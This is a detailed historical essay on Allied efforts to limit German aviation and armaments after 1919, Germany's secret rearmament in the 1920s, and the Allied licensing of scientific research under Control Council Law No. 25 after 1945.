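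In February 1922 the Commission counted 190 aircraft that German firms had built, or were still building, in defiance of the ban. About 100 of them were Junkers F 13s, small all-metal airliners. The makers replied that the Allies had approved these types as civil and had never withdrawn the approval. The two sides settled on a quarter of the aircraft for the Allies, with the rest impounded until the ban ended. Junkers owed 25 F 13s, but many of its aircraft were already in the United States, Colombia, the Netherlands or Danzig. (Danzig was a free city outside Germany with no import ban of its own. Several F 13s moved to its register by having a small "z" painted after the German "D".)

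That month the Allies declared the deliveries complete, and the ban ended on 5 May 1922, nearly 28 months after it began.

### The Nine Rules

The Allies replaced the ban with the definitions that Germany had promised to accept. The Germans called them the *Begriffsbestimmungen* and the British the Nine Rules. Victor Laurent-Eynac, the French under-secretary for air, outlined them in a statement reported in *German Air Traffic*, a 1922 article in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. Seven rules defined military aircraft and airships. The other two required Germany to declare all its aviation factories, register every aircraft, pilot and trainee, and keep no more spare engines and parts than civil flying needed.

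The table applies the main limits to the A.E.G. J, a converted wartime biplane that Deutsche Luft-Reederei flew as an airliner. The figures for the aircraft are for the Benz-engined version and come from the reference site flyingmachines.ru.

| Feature | Limit in 1922 | A.E.G. J |
|---|---|---|
| Flight without a pilot | Forbidden | Passes |
| Military fittings | Forbidden | Passes if the airline has removed them |
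| Ceiling | 4,000 m | About 4,500 m, so it fails |
| Top speed at 2,000 m | 170 km/h | 150 km/h, so it passes |
| Useful load, including crew and instruments | 600 kg | 520 kg even with fuel, so it passes |

The rules also limited fuel, and therefore range, but Laurent-Eynac gave no figure to compare with the A.E.G.'s four hours of endurance. He gave no figure for engine power either. Vocke calls drastic limits on power the main part of the rules, and *German Aircraft* (Evening Post, 1922), a report on the Franco-British agreement behind the rules, lists engine power along with weight, dimensions and speed.

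An aircraft that broke even one limit counted as military, so on these figures a slow biplane that could carry only a few passengers was military. Yet four of the type were still flying in 1926, when they passed to the new national airline, Lufthansa. Perhaps the inspectors measured the ceiling with a heavier load, which would have lowered it, or made an exception for aircraft already on the air routes.

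The Allies made no exception for the Staaken E 4/20, a four-engined metal airliner that Adolf Rohrbach had designed and the Zeppelin works had finished in September 1920. It carried 12 to 18 passengers and flew at more than 200 km/h, when the best fighters were hardly faster. Twelve passengers at 75 kg each weigh 900 kg, so it exceeded the limits on both load and speed. The Allies had it scrapped in November 1922. They also ordered the destruction of six aircraft that a government survey office used for aerial photographs, though they had approved these earlier.

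Vocke says the Commission destroyed some aircraft in 1921 for breaking definitions that had not yet been published. The US State Department's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)* reports that the Conference of Ambassadors approved seven of the nine rules in June 1921, ten months before Germany received them, which could explain how this happened.

German manufacturers protested that no sharp line between civil and military aircraft existed yet, and that the Allies really wanted to cripple their industry. The director of their association also told a Daily Telegraph correspondent that the rules made flying more dangerous (*German Aircraft*, Papers Past). The airlines' international association held that two-thirds of an aircraft's power should be enough for normal flight, leaving a third for bad weather. The safety objection was a good one, because the rules limited top speed and a designer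 who added reserve power risked having the aircraft classed as military.

The rules also limited rigid airships to 30,000 cubic metres and other types to smaller volumes. According to the US State Department, the Conference of Ambassadors had meanwhile approved an American request for a German-built airship of about 70,000 cubic metres.

### The Guarantee Committee

The Allies still needed somebody to check new aircraft. The Aeronautical Commission's mandate covered only the clauses with deadlines, and those had now been met. Article 213 gave the League its right of investigation, and in December 1920 a British Foreign Office minute, History Commons' *Inter-Allied Aeronautical Commission of Control* (1920), had called carrying out the article "purely a matter for the League of Nations". The League had no inspectors, so the Allies created the Aeronautical Committee of Guarantee, or Guarantee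 Committee, which replaced the Commission in May 1922.

The Committee was much smaller than the Commission and was run by another British officer, Group Captain Arthur Burdett. German manufacturers had to send it a description of each new aircraft before they started building. The Committee compared the design with the Nine Rules, published the types it approved, and visited the factories. This was more efficient than searching hangars, because a firm learned that its aircraft was illegal before it had spent money building one. It also gave the Allies an excellent view of German engineering, and Vocke is surprised at how little they did with it. Firms submitted designs they might never build so that they could later choose between several approved versions.

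Fixed limits go out of date quickly when a technology improves every year. The Allies had promised to review the rules every two years, but by the end of May 1924 they had made no change, although Germany had asked for one in March. They set new limits in June 1925. According to Hansard's *German Aviation Restrictions*, the main changes raised the permitted speed from 170 to 180 km/h and the useful load from 600 to 900 kg. The load limit rose by half, so Vocke's claim that the rules hardly changed is fair about the speed but not the load.

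### The rules turned on British airliners

The treaty gave Allied aircraft free passage over Germany only until 1 January 1923. After that the German government could refuse them, and Germany lay across many of Europe's most useful air routes. Hansard (1922) reports that Germany made reciprocity a condition of British flights into the occupied Rhineland from that date. During the occupation of the Ruhr, Germany also confiscated 14 French aircraft that had no German permit.

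A British aircraft entering Germany counted as civil if it was designed for commercial use and was not of a military type, while a German one had to meet the Allies' Nine Rules (Hansard, 1923). In 1924 the German government said that it would stop admitting Imperial Airways aircraft that were not "civil" under the same rules. Some of the British national airline's aircraft did not meet them, which put British ministers in an awkward position. Hansard (1924) records a minister telling Parliament about talks with the Germans.

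### Factories abroad and gliders at home

The rules applied to aircraft built in Germany, so German firms built elsewhere. Anthony Fokker had already left for the Netherlands in 1920. Vocke says the German government then paid other manufacturers to open foreign branches because it feared the country would otherwise fall permanently behind. Junkers went to the Soviet Union and Sweden, Dornier to Switzerland and Italy, Rohrbach to Denmark and Heinkel to Sweden. Junkers built military aircraft at its Soviet factory in Fili, outside Moscow, with secret support from the German army.

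The army also took an interest in the rules themselves. In August 1922 Junkers discussed the definitions with a major from the defence ministry and an official from the foreign ministry. The company's confidential record of the meeting is Veiel (1922), *Vertrauliche Niederschrift von Veiel über die Besprechung mit Major Wilberg*.

The Allies could see the factories going up abroad but had no right to inspect them. Laurent-Eynac admitted that German construction in Holland, Switzerland and Spain was "a delicate point". He hoped that the treaty's ban on importing military aircraft would keep the products out of Germany. But according to Vocke, by 1925 aircraft that broke the rules were flying in Germany under Swedish, Swiss or Italian registration.

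Those who stayed in Germany could fly gliders, which had no engine or fuel for the rules to limit. Enthusiasts met each summer on the Wasserkuppe, a mountain in the Rhön hills. The best flight of 1920 covered 1.83 km in under two and a half minutes. *Rhön Soaring Flight Competition, 1921* (Hoff, 1922) records about 120 competitive flights, the longest 3.9 km. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the national air-sport association had 50,000 members after nine years. Some of this growth would probably have happened without the rules, because gliders were cheap and Germany had many unemployed pilots.

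### The Paris agreement of May 1926

After Locarno, the Allies had less reason to keep the limits and stood to gain more from an agreement on air routes. In April 1926, talks in Paris were still stuck on Germany's wish to employ former air force officers in commercial aviation, according to Papers Past's *An Air-Service Question*. The two sides settled on 22 May, when Germany confirmed that it would have no military or naval air force, and the Allies dropped the Nine Rules and agreed to withdraw the Guarantee Committee. France and Germany signed a convention on air navigation the same day, so overflight was probably part of the bargain.

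Some restrictions survived. Over the next six years, no more than 36 members of the German army and navy could hold pilot's licences. Fifty policemen could also hold them, but the police could not own aircraft. Germany had to keep lists of its aviation factories, engines, pilots and flying organisations for the League to consult. German regulations still banned armour, weapon mountings, remote-controlled aircraft and the military training of pilots. These appear to be the regulations described in *German Holds Control of Air*, from Utah Digital Newspapers.

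The Conference of Ambassadors dissolved the Guarantee Committee on 1 September 1926, a week before Germany joined the League. The League's preparatory commission on disarmament then used the Nine Rules as a basis for trying to distinguish civil from military aircraft for all countries. It worked on this for several years but never produced a general agreement.

### Whether the limits delayed German air power

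The French feared that Germany would build a reserve air force disguised as an airline. Laurent-Eynac thought that German industry could soon produce between 5,000 and 20,000 commercial aircraft. At the time, Germany had 225 aircraft available for civil transport, 100 of which were old military aircraft in bad condition, according to Hansard (1922). *Civil Aviation* (Otago Daily Times, 1922) reports that Germany's seven airlines carried only 6,820 passengers in 1921. Airlines of that size could not have paid for thousands of aircraft, so Laurent-Eynac's estimate looks far too high unless the government had bought them.

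The ban and the Nine Rules held German aviation back for a time. Under the ban, aircraft makers survived by making other goods, such as suitcases and cutlery at Junkers and furniture at Albatros. The rules then kept German designs well below foreign standards until 1926. But this probably did little to delay the air force that Hitler's government announced in March 1935. Designs from 1922 would have been obsolete by then even without the rules. A new air force needed engineers, factories and pilots. Germany had kept many of its engineers at work abroad, and the army had trained pilots secretly at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union.

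Two advanced German aircraft predate the limits, which weakens the argument that the limits made German designers better by forcing them to get more out of less power. The F 13, an all-metal monoplane when most aircraft were still biplanes, first flew in June 1919, three days before Germany signed the treaty. The Staaken E 4/20, which had an exceptionally clean airframe, was also finished before the rules existed, and the Allies scrapped it largely because it was fast. A limit on engine power may encourage efficient design, but a limit on speed removes much of the reward for it. Gliding supports the argument better, since a pilot without an engine has to care about drag.

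There is some truth in the complaint that the limits mainly hurt honest commerce. An airline at Lörrach went out of business and a survey office lost its aircraft, while Junkers, which had built about 100 aircraft in defiance of the ban, could move production to countries where the inspectors had no authority. Still, the airlines were never entirely civilian. The army had used their aircraft in 1919 and 1920, and Vocke says the army kept supporting civil aviation until 1932.

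## German secret rearmament and the quarrel over its causes

The German army's borrowed airliners and its support for Junkers in Russia were part of a wider programme of secret rearmament. General von Seeckt, who commanded the army until 1926, started the programme in 1920, according to Tanner. Seeckt could not hide a large army from the inspectors, and he mostly didn't try. He concentrated on what would help Germany build one later, such as staff officers, experienced sergeants, weapon designs, and practice with tanks and aircraft.

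### The General Staff and the cadre army

Seeckt divided the work of the banned Great General Staff, which had planned Germany's wars, among several offices of the army command and the defence ministry. The most important was the *Truppenamt*, or Troop Office, which had sections for operations, organisation, statistics and training. It also contained a secret air staff of three men, which grew to fifteen after the French occupied the Ruhr. The statistics section housed Special Group R, which handled the army's dealings with the Soviet Union.

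Because Seeckt had scattered the general staff's functions, the inspectors did not recognise the revived staff until 1923–24. In January 1930, after the inspectors had gone, General Milne, the head of the British army, reported that the German defence ministry's telephone directory listed a section called "Generalstab", which the official army list left out. He did not think this conclusive, but he had little doubt that at least the nucleus of the old staff existed again.

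The historian Harold Gordon, whom Burns and Urquidi cite, argues that the Troop Office was legal, because the treaty banned only the Great General Staff and even a small army needs somebody to plan its operations. He has a point, and it shows why the ban was hard to inspect. Inspectors would have struggled to tell an officer planning for 21 divisions from one planning for the seven infantry divisions that Germany was allowed.

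The army was a cadre, a core of leaders and instructors around which a much larger force could form. Foch had warned in 1919 that long-serving professionals would suit this purpose better than conscripts, and Seeckt proved him right. Some writers claim that 40,000 of Seeckt's 100,000 men were non-commissioned officers. In the imperial army of 1914, the proportion had been about 6 per cent. The Conference of Ambassadors evidently saw the danger, because in March 1926 it limited non-commissioned officers to a quarter of the enlisted men.

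Seeckt's army also got round the twelve-year terms of service by discharging men early and training others in their place. The inspectors caught this and, in their report on the general inspection of 1924–25, put early discharges at 25 per cent of the army's strength and estimated that Germany really had at least 180,000 effectives. The practice later revived on a smaller scale, and the British military attaché in Berlin thought that about 7,000 men received illegal training in 1929.

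From 1925 the German army planned to mobilise 21 divisions, or about 300,000 men. Its Ordnance Office considered this unrealistic because there weren't enough weapons, so the army prepared for an emergency force of 16 divisions instead.

### Testing and training in the Soviet Union

Germany and Soviet Russia both stood outside the postwar settlement. Germany could offer the military technology and expertise the Soviets needed, and Russia could offer the Germans somewhere to use forbidden weapons. In July 1920, during the Soviet offensive against Poland, the Control Commission asked the German government to stop a train carrying 100 cannon and 10,000 guns to Russia. Tanner reports that the government deliberately ignored the requests.

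The two armies were in contact by 1921 at the latest. On 15 March 1922 the German army signed a preliminary contract with Junkers to build aircraft in the Soviet Union, and talks followed on flying, shells, poison gas and tanks. Three of the resulting projects were particularly important:

- At Lipetsk, the German army opened an airfield in 1924. It trained about 120 fighter pilots there by 1933 and nearly 100 observers by 1930, when it moved observer training to Brunswick in Germany.
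- At Trotsk, near Samara, a German-funded factory was to make chlorine, phosgene and other gases. It closed in 1925, after the Russians complained that the Germans were withholding information. Tanner places the gas experiments at Saratov, which may have been a separate venture.
- At Kazan, the two sides agreed to work on tanks and artillery.

Tanner says the arrangements for Kazan, Saratov and Lipetsk were made before the Treaty of Rapallo, which restored relations between Germany and Soviet Russia in April 1922. Burns and Urquidi say that only administrative arrangements existed before the end of 1922 and that the negotiations over tanks came later. Burns and Urquidi's dates seem more likely, though Tanner may mean the first understandings rather than working sites.

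Seeckt wanted to keep all this from the civilian government. In September 1922 he wrote that even its "official knowledge" of these activities "must be entirely excluded". But later research in the German documents found that the leading members of every cabinet in the 1920s knew at least generally about the army's secret operations, and that some actively supported them. They probably didn't know the details, since Tanner says the military never told them the full extent of its work with the Soviets.

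Not everyone the army approached was willing to help. The chemical company I.G. Farben refused to give the army information on gas weapons, apparently because it feared for its business abroad. By 1931 officials in the Troop Office were asking whether the gas programme was worth continuing.

The Control Commission had almost no chance of finding any of this for itself, because its right of access stopped at the German border.

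### The disclosure of December 1926

In December 1926, days before the Allies agreed to withdraw the Control Commission, the Manchester Guardian reported that the German army had produced warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union and brought them into Germany. Its sources were German Social Democrats. The allegations were then raised in the German parliament and the Soviets confirmed them, but the Allies took no action.

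The Allies had very strong evidence. It came from Germans and concerned some of the weapons that Part V banned outright, and the other party to the arrangement admitted it. Tanner's explanation is that the Allies were more afraid of a German-Soviet alliance. This makes sense if they thought that punishing Germany would push it further towards Moscow, even though the breaches were already part of the friendship between the two armies.

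Newspapers had already reported the army's illegal weapons when General Wilhelm Heye, Seeckt's successor, described them to the German cabinet on 26 February 1927, less than a month after the inspectors left. He said the army had secret stocks of about 350,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns, 400 mine throwers, 600 light guns and 75 heavy guns. The inspectors had missed a substantial number of weapons, although the rifles amounted to only about 6 per cent of the number Germany had surrendered. Heye complained that the ammunition would last for a single day of battle, and that the army had no heavy artillery, tanks, pilots or gas weapons.

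The navy had also hidden weapons. It kept 3,675 sea mines although the naval inspectors had authorised 1,065, and it scrapped only ten of the 99 guns it had taken from surplus warships.

### Submarines from a Dutch company

In 1922 Krupp set up a company in the Netherlands, the *Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw* (roughly, "shipbuilding engineering office"), and staffed it with its own naval designers from Kiel. The German navy subsidised the company so that Germany would keep its knowledge of submarines while the treaty barred it from having them.

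The designers eventually had a 750-ton submarine built at Cadiz, Spain, which became the model for Germany's later U-25 and U-26. They also had 250-ton boats built in Finland from drawings made in the Netherlands, and these served as prototypes for U-1 to U-24. Tanner adds that German submarine crews trained in the Netherlands, Spain and Finland.

Burns and Urquidi think this work may have been a legal way round the treaty because private firms did it abroad, which is generous given that the navy was paying for it. They also quote a Krupp memorandum, known from documents found after 1945, that records a January 1922 agreement between the firm and the defence ministry "jointly to circumvent" the treaty. The navy's leaders clearly knew about the Dutch company, but it is less certain how much they told the cabinet in the company's early years. The naval inspectors, who had no authority to follow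 the designers abroad, left in September 1924. By 1930, however, Milne was describing the use of foreign firms, in countries including the Netherlands and Finland, as accepted German policy.

### Paying for it

The inspectors had no right to examine military spending, so the army could quietly fund flying schools, which trained officers under cover of sport. A company sponsored by the navy ran courses for observers. After 1925 the army set aside nearly ten million marks for its flying units. About half went to the schools, aircraft maintenance and air-raid precautions, roughly three million to research and testing, and two million to Lipetsk.

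Germany's concealment was far from perfect. British officers who studied the German budget closely found large subsidies to arms manufacturers, and an American military attaché in Paris listed diverted appropriations among the reasons the French no longer trusted Germany. But the budget showed only that a firm was receiving money. Finding out how the firm used it would have required access to its books and workshops.

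### The pocket battleships

Some of Germany's most impressive rearmament was more or less open. Article 190 allowed the navy to replace its old battleships with new ones of up to 10,000 tons. The drafters presumably expected weak ships for coastal defence, but they didn't limit the size of the guns. In 1928 Germany began building the first of three *Panzerschiffe*, or "pocket battleships". Its electrically welded hull saved weight for heavier armament, and its diesel engines gave it a very long range.

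The other naval powers had agreed in Washington in 1922 to limit their own 10,000-ton cruisers to 8-inch guns. The German ship carried six 11-inch guns, so it could outgun any cruiser, but at 26 knots it was slower than the foreign cruisers, which could exceed 32. The German government could not hide a warship of this size and didn't need to, since the British worried about the new technology but took no steps to stop it.

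Germany never used its full naval quota. The treaty allowed eight armoured ships and a combined 32 destroyers and torpedo boats, but the navy built only three armoured ships, 12 destroyers and five torpedo boats. Burns and Urquidi attribute this to lack of money and the republic's indifference to the navy. So Germany did not always want to exceed a limit, even an unpopular one.

### What the Allies knew after the inspectors left

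Burns and Urquidi conclude that attachés and spies were about as good at finding violations after 1927 as the Control Commission had been before. Milne's report listed eight kinds of violation, from chemical warfare to industrial mobilisation. Two years later Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, the British attaché in Berlin, described an anti-tank gun that the German army was issuing as a wooden dummy. Only the barrel and part of the frame were wood. The sights, shield and rest of the carriage were steel, and he thought soldiers could fit real barrels within a few hours if the army had them in storage.

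Neither Milne nor Marshall-Cornwall thought Germany was dangerous yet. Milne said its army was not a menace to the peace of Europe, and Marshall-Cornwall wrote that "petty restrictions engender petty evasions". Foch's committee was much less forgiving. It complained that a general and two other officers had attended a ski championship in the demilitarised Black Forest. It also searched trade catalogues and found the Rohrbach company advertising military aircraft from its Copenhagen branch. The British would not sign the committee's protests because they held that supervision now belonged to the League of Nations. The Conference of Ambassadors dissolved in 1931, and the League never investigated.

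Violations do not seem to have increased when the inspectors left. The historian Berenice Carroll, who studied the German army's mobilisation plans, found no significant acceleration after 1927. She lists other restraints, including German law, the many Germans who approved of disarmament, the reluctance of businessmen to take risks, and the government's fear of damaging its foreign policy. The depression also left the army competing for scarce money.

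### The end of Part V, 1932–1936

The League's long-delayed Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in 1932. The German government demanded equal military status, which Melville, in *The Russian Face of Germany*, took to mean rearmament. His book was about the German army's secret relations with the Soviets, which anyone could read about by then. On 11 December the other powers conceded "equality of rights" in principle. Around this time, before Hitler took office, the German army ordered every infantry company to grow by about 20 men from April 1933, which would bring the army to roughly 102,500 men.

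Hitler left the conference in October 1933 and decided soon afterwards to have 21 divisions, the figure in the army's old mobilisation plan. Burns and Urquidi print two later estimates of how the army grew, by Mueller-Hillebrand and Castellan:

| Date | Mueller-Hillebrand | Castellan |
|---|---|---|
| April 1933 | 102,000 | 130,000 |
| Autumn 1933 | 110,000 | 160,000 |
| April 1934 | 170,000 | 215,000 |
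| Autumn 1934 | 240,000 | 290,000 |

French intelligence put the German army at about 140,000 men in October 1933, between the two estimates. The French had sent the British a dossier on German rearmament that August and wanted to take the matter to the League. The British War Office agreed with 90 per cent of the evidence, but the Foreign Office avoided replying for months because it feared for the Disarmament Conference. In December Sir John Simon, the foreign secretary, gave another reason, saying that British information came from secret sources and the government could not offer it as proof. In January 1934 the British warned that going to the League would mean "a direct conflict between our two countries", and the French apparently gave up.

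Simon may have been looking for an excuse, but the difficulty was real. Spies could tell the British government that Germany was rearming, while inspectors could have said so publicly and shown where. Inspectors might also have corrected some wild estimates. In December 1933 the French general Debeney estimated that Germany had about 2,700,000 available men, according to the Evening Post's *Military Strength* (1933), but only 140,000 were regular soldiers. The rest included a million Nazi storm troopers and 1,300,000 war veterans under forty. Burns and Urquidi believe such estimates were one reason the French failed to see how strong they still were when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936.

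Hitler was careful until Germany recovered the Saar on 1 March 1935, because France might otherwise have occupied the coal-mining region, which was under League administration. On 9 March he announced that Germany had an air force, and on 16 March he repudiated the military clauses, brought back conscription and set a target of 36 divisions, or 550,000 men. In June Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany that effectively ended the naval clauses. German troops entered the Rhineland the next spring, ending the last restriction.

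### Groener: disarmament caused the illegal arming

General Wilhelm Groener, Germany's defence minister from 1928 to 1932, told parliament early in his term that the treaty "shackles us in a manner scarcely endurable to a sovereign nation", as TIME's *Foreign News* reported. In a 1933 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which Tanner summarises, he blamed Part V for Germany's paramilitary organisations, such as the nationalist veterans' league Stahlhelm, the pro-republican Reichsbanner and the Nazis. He argued that young men who could no longer do military service had joined private armies instead.

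The dates are a problem for this argument. The Stahlhelm formed on Christmas Day 1918, six months before Germany signed the treaty. According to one contemporary study, the unofficial groups were largest around 1924, shrank until 1929 and then grew again as the economy collapsed. The ban on conscription was in force throughout, so it can't explain why membership fell and then rose. Italy had been on the winning side and kept conscription, yet a paramilitary movement took power there in 1922.

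Groener is more convincing about why the army supported such groups. With only 100,000 men, it could not guard the disputed border with Poland. When fighting broke out in Upper Silesia in 1921, Seeckt supplied the German irregulars with weapons and with officers in civilian clothes. The army also maintained the "Black Reichswehr", a force of 20,000 to 80,000 men disguised as labour troops, until one of its leaders attempted a coup in 1923. Germany had reason to feel exposed, since even in 1929 Poland had more than 250,000 soldiers and France over 350,000 in Europe alone. A larger legal army would probably have needed fewer irregulars, though Seeckt would presumably still have wanted tanks.

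### Morgan: Germany never meant to comply

Brigadier Morgan, who had been an inspector with the Control Commission, held that Germany never intended to disarm and that the Allies gave up. *Disarming Germany* (Patea & Waverley Press, 1925) quotes him on the danger inspectors faced: "Some of our officers had narrow shaves from revolver shots."

Morgan's account fits the army very well. Seeckt was evading the treaty from 1920, when the inspectors had barely started. The Krupp agreement and the Junkers contract both date from early 1922, before the French occupied the Ruhr. The occupation therefore did not start the army's cheating, although Burns and Urquidi say that the cheating became systematic only afterward.

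Germany did not act as one on rearmament. Ministers knew about the evasions and mostly tolerated them, but the same governments had millions of rifles destroyed. I.G. Farben turned away the army, and Social Democrats exposed the army's evasions. If the whole country had been waiting for the inspectors to leave, rearmament should have accelerated when they left in 1927, but Carroll found that it didn't.

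Morgan was right that the Allies gave up, but Britain's refusal to act in late 1933 was a worse instance than the withdrawal of the inspectors in 1927, when the German army had only a day's ammunition. By late 1933 the German government was plainly hostile, and the War Office largely accepted a French dossier on German rearmament.

### Tanner: the others never disarmed

Tanner blames the failure of the postwar order more on the League members' inability to disarm themselves than on the one-sided disarmament of Germany. But he also faults the one-sided arrangement for leaving Germans deeply frustrated. Their leaders, he says, believed that it made their vulnerability permanent and that illegal rearmament was "the only way to respond". He thinks that, in the long run, the resentment did more harm than the disarmament did good.

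Broken promises cannot explain how the evasions began, because in 1920 nobody could yet say that general disarmament had failed. The conference meant to produce it was still twelve years away. Germany could also respond without rearming illegally, and its government negotiated Allied troops out of Cologne and the inspectors out of Berlin. The army's expansion of 1932 also fits Tanner's argument poorly. Historians disagree about whether the order went out in August or after the declaration of 11 December. An August order would mean the army decided to expand while the conference was still sitting, and a December order would have come just after Germany had won the principle of equality.

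His argument explains what the Allies did much better than it explains why Germany cheated. In 1934 the British Foreign Office admitted that it had been inclined to take German violations "for granted" because it hoped that a general treaty would soon legalize some of them. Many British officials had come to think it unreasonable to hold Germany to limits that no other great power accepted. The one-sidedness of Part V may therefore have done more to weaken enforcement than to cause the cheating.

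A proper test of Morgan's explanation against Tanner's would need a defeated country whose neighbours did reduce their forces as promised. If its generals still cheated, that would support Morgan; if they stopped, it would support Tanner. Germany's neighbours never tried this, so the closest evidence is the timing, which favours Morgan on the army and Tanner on the Allies.

### What the evasions were worth after 1933

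The illegal work of the 1920s gave Hitler very few soldiers. Tanner calculates that even if Germany had mobilised everybody it had trained illegally, its army would have been smaller than the French forces already on active duty. The army took more than 18 months to reach the 300,000 men Hitler had ordered, because weapons were short and the supposed reserves were badly trained. The secret General Staff had also produced far too few staff officers. The police, about whom the Allies had complained for years, were more useful. By the summer of 1935 the army had absorbed enough of them to form three infantry divisions.

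Germany also had no large hidden arsenals. In 1931 the army had ten tanks and 70 military aircraft. A secret survey in 1928 found only three unauthorised firms making arms and ammunition, and cartridge production was well under half of what 21 divisions would need.

The design work was more valuable. Krupp, Daimler and Rheinmetall each received money in 1928 to design and build two light tanks, and Krupp delivered its first five production tanks in August 1933 and another hundred in 1934. Gustav Krupp claimed in 1942 that his firm had worked out the basics of tank armament and turrets by 1926. He had strong reason to exaggerate by then, but the quick start of production suggests that his claim was at least partly true.

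The benefit to the air force is harder to judge. German firms had been designing military aircraft abroad for years, so The Spectator's *Germany's Armed Strength* overstated its case in claiming that Germany had no experience of building warplanes in 1933. But it also said that Göring had to buy 176 engines and eight transport and mail planes from British and American factories. These purchases suggest that secret design work had not given Germany an industry able to supply an air force. Its factories made about 30 aircraft a month in 1933 and 425 a month in 1936, after Hitler had started paying for them on a large scale.

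Submarines are the clearest case. Hitler approved the assembly of twelve at the beginning of 1935, months before the naval agreement with Britain made them legal. The navy could start building that year because the Dutch company had already designed the boats, and shipyards in Spain and Finland had built the prototypes.

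## Licensing scientific research in occupied Germany, 1945–1955

Inspectors in the 1920s had to ask German officials to unlock doors, but after Germany's complete surrender in 1945 there was no German government to ask. The American, British, French and Soviet armies each governed a zone, and their commanders met in Berlin as the Control Council, which made laws for the whole country.

The victors decided to control research as well as weapons. Design work had been the most valuable part of Germany's secret rearmament in the 1920s. Germany had since built the V-1 and V-2 missiles, and German scientists had pioneered nuclear fission. Edelstein (1948) writes in *Science as Reparations* that this was enough to frighten Allied leaders "into drastic views" of German science. Edelstein, who had advised the American secretary of state on reparations, adds that the Allies never agreed on how much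 scientific organisation to leave in Germany.

### Banning subjects or banning people

British experts doubted that anybody could supervise all of German science, even under military occupation. *Deutsche Forschung und internationale Integration 1945-1955*, Stamm-Kuhlmann's history of how German scientists returned to international life, quotes their view that an attempt to watch everything, including basic research, "would tend to defeat its own object". On 8 November 1945, Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, signed a cabinet paper that proposed naming the dangerous fields, controlling those, and giving the rest "free play". The paper also recommended encouraging Germans to publish their results, which would presumably have made their work easier to monitor.

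Another British official doubted the whole effort. He noted that Germany had started a world war before there were any Nazis, and he expected weapons scientists to maintain their skills by working on "peaceful" inventions, then return to weapons as soon as the Allies left. If the Allies banned anyone, he argued, they should bar everyone who had done military research from all scientific work. Stamm-Kuhlmann thinks he was close to the truth, because peaceful and military research do not differ in kind.

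The official also had a point about enforcement, since a list of names is much easier to check than the purpose of an experiment. But his rule would have wasted many talented people, including some the Allies wanted to employ themselves. The Control Council instead banned certain subjects of research.

### Law No. 25

The four powers agreed on Control Council Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research*, on 29 April 1946. The British were surprised that it passed so easily, because American occupation policy had seemed much more punitive.

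Article I dissolved all technical military organisations. It required the destruction or removal of purely military buildings and equipment, but Germans could use anything with a possible peacetime purpose if the military government agreed.

Article II banned applied research on anything "wholly or primarily" military, and on every subject in Schedule A, whatever the purpose. The Control Council (1946) put these subjects in Schedule A:

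- applied nuclear physics
- applied aerodynamics, aircraft structures and aircraft engines
- rockets, jet propulsion and gas turbines
- applied hydrodynamics, shipbuilding and the behaviour of ships
- radio, infra-red and sound waves used to detect objects, to locate or steer vehicles and missiles, or to destroy living matter (except in medicine)
- electronic coding and secure speech
- the chemicals in Schedule C, and methods of making those in Schedule D

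Schedule C covered explosives, propellants, rocket fuels, war gases and highly toxic products of bacteria or plants. The Control Council exempted chlorine and phosgene, which armies had used as weapons in the First World War but the chemical industry also needed. Schedule B required written permission from the zone commander for applied research on subjects including ball bearings, radio valves, synthetic rubber, synthetic oil, industrial explosives and non-medical uses of radioactivity.

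These lists were much clearer than Part V, which left "war material" undefined. They were also much stricter than the Nine Rules of 1922, because they barred German engineers from all applied work on aerodynamics, even for slow aeroplanes.

Under Article IV, only institutes authorised by the zone commander could do research, and he could inspect them. Article V obliged each institute to send him a technical report every four months, with enough data for a competent person to check the results. For each problem it studied, the institute had to give the title, scope, possible applications, person in charge, cost and source of funding. It also had to send him an annual report in plainer language and, if he asked, its accounts and a full inventory of its equipment.

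Article VI required institutes to register their scientific and technical staff and to remove senior people who had been more than nominal Nazis. Past weapons work was not in itself grounds for dismissal, so the Control Council had rejected the sceptical official's advice outright.

The remaining articles made directors and heads of units personally responsible. A military government court could sentence an offender to up to five years in prison or up to fifteen years' hard labour and, in serious cases, to death or hard labour for life. It could also dissolve the institute and confiscate its property. It is not clear that any court ever imposed the heavier penalties on a scientist.

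### Where applied research began

Much depended on the two definitions in Article VII. Fundamental research was exploratory work aimed at discovering new knowledge, theories, laws of nature, compounds or materials. Applied research covered four activities:

- turning scientific knowledge, old or new, to industrial use
- taking the results of fundamental research to the pilot plant or engineering stage
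- improving a known industrial process or introducing a new one
- testing new devices and pre-production models in practice

None of these four activities is specifically military, so a great deal of ordinary industrial work counted as applied research.

Article III banned fundamental research only if it was wholly or primarily military, or if it needed installations whose size or special construction would make them valuable for applied military research. Under these rules, a few typical projects would have come out as follows:

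| Project | Type of research | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the fragments of split uranium atoms with a small neutron source | Fundamental, on a Schedule A subject | Allowed at an authorised institute after written notice |
| Building a reactor to study the same process | Fundamental, but the equipment has military value | Banned by Article III |
| Finding a cheaper way to refine uranium for a reactor | Applied, Schedule A | Banned by Article II |
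| Making ball bearings last longer | Applied, Schedule B | Needs written permission |
| Making a better nail varnish | Applied, on neither schedule | Allowed at an authorised institute after written notice |

A physicist could therefore move from legal to illegal work by building something bigger, even if his research question stayed the same. This was probably the most practical rule in the law, because inspectors can see a reactor but not what a scientist intends to do with a result. The rule was much less useful against research that needed only a small laboratory, or pencil and paper. For example, a mathematical institute in Berlin reported that it was working on methods of solving the equations for viscous fluids. That was fundamental research by any reasonable reading, but engineers use the same equations to calculate the drag on a ship or a wing.

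### What the institutes filed

The Americans implemented the law in their zone through regulations called Title 27, from 30 July 1946. OMGUS, the American military government, was already amending them by 12 November. An institute had to apply for authorisation, apply separately for any Schedule B project, and then give notice of new work and report on old work every four months. It also had to supply a staff register, a form on each person, and full details of its premises and apparatus.

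So the Allies obtained something close to the baseline that the Control Commission had lacked. The institutes still supplied the figures, but this time occupation troops were in every town and no German army remained to hide things from the Allies. It is much less clear how many inspectors went to check the figures.

The CIA's *Research Establishments* (1951) is a 497-page index to the reports from the American zone and the American sector of Berlin for 1946 to 1948. It lists Justus Petri, a Berlin physicist who worked on theoretical atomic physics and meteorology. Nearby entries cover Clara Helene Ahnert, who was researching the manufacture of fingernail preparations, and a botanist who wanted to extract potash and cellulose from papyrus. A fisheries institute reported on rigor mortis in fish.

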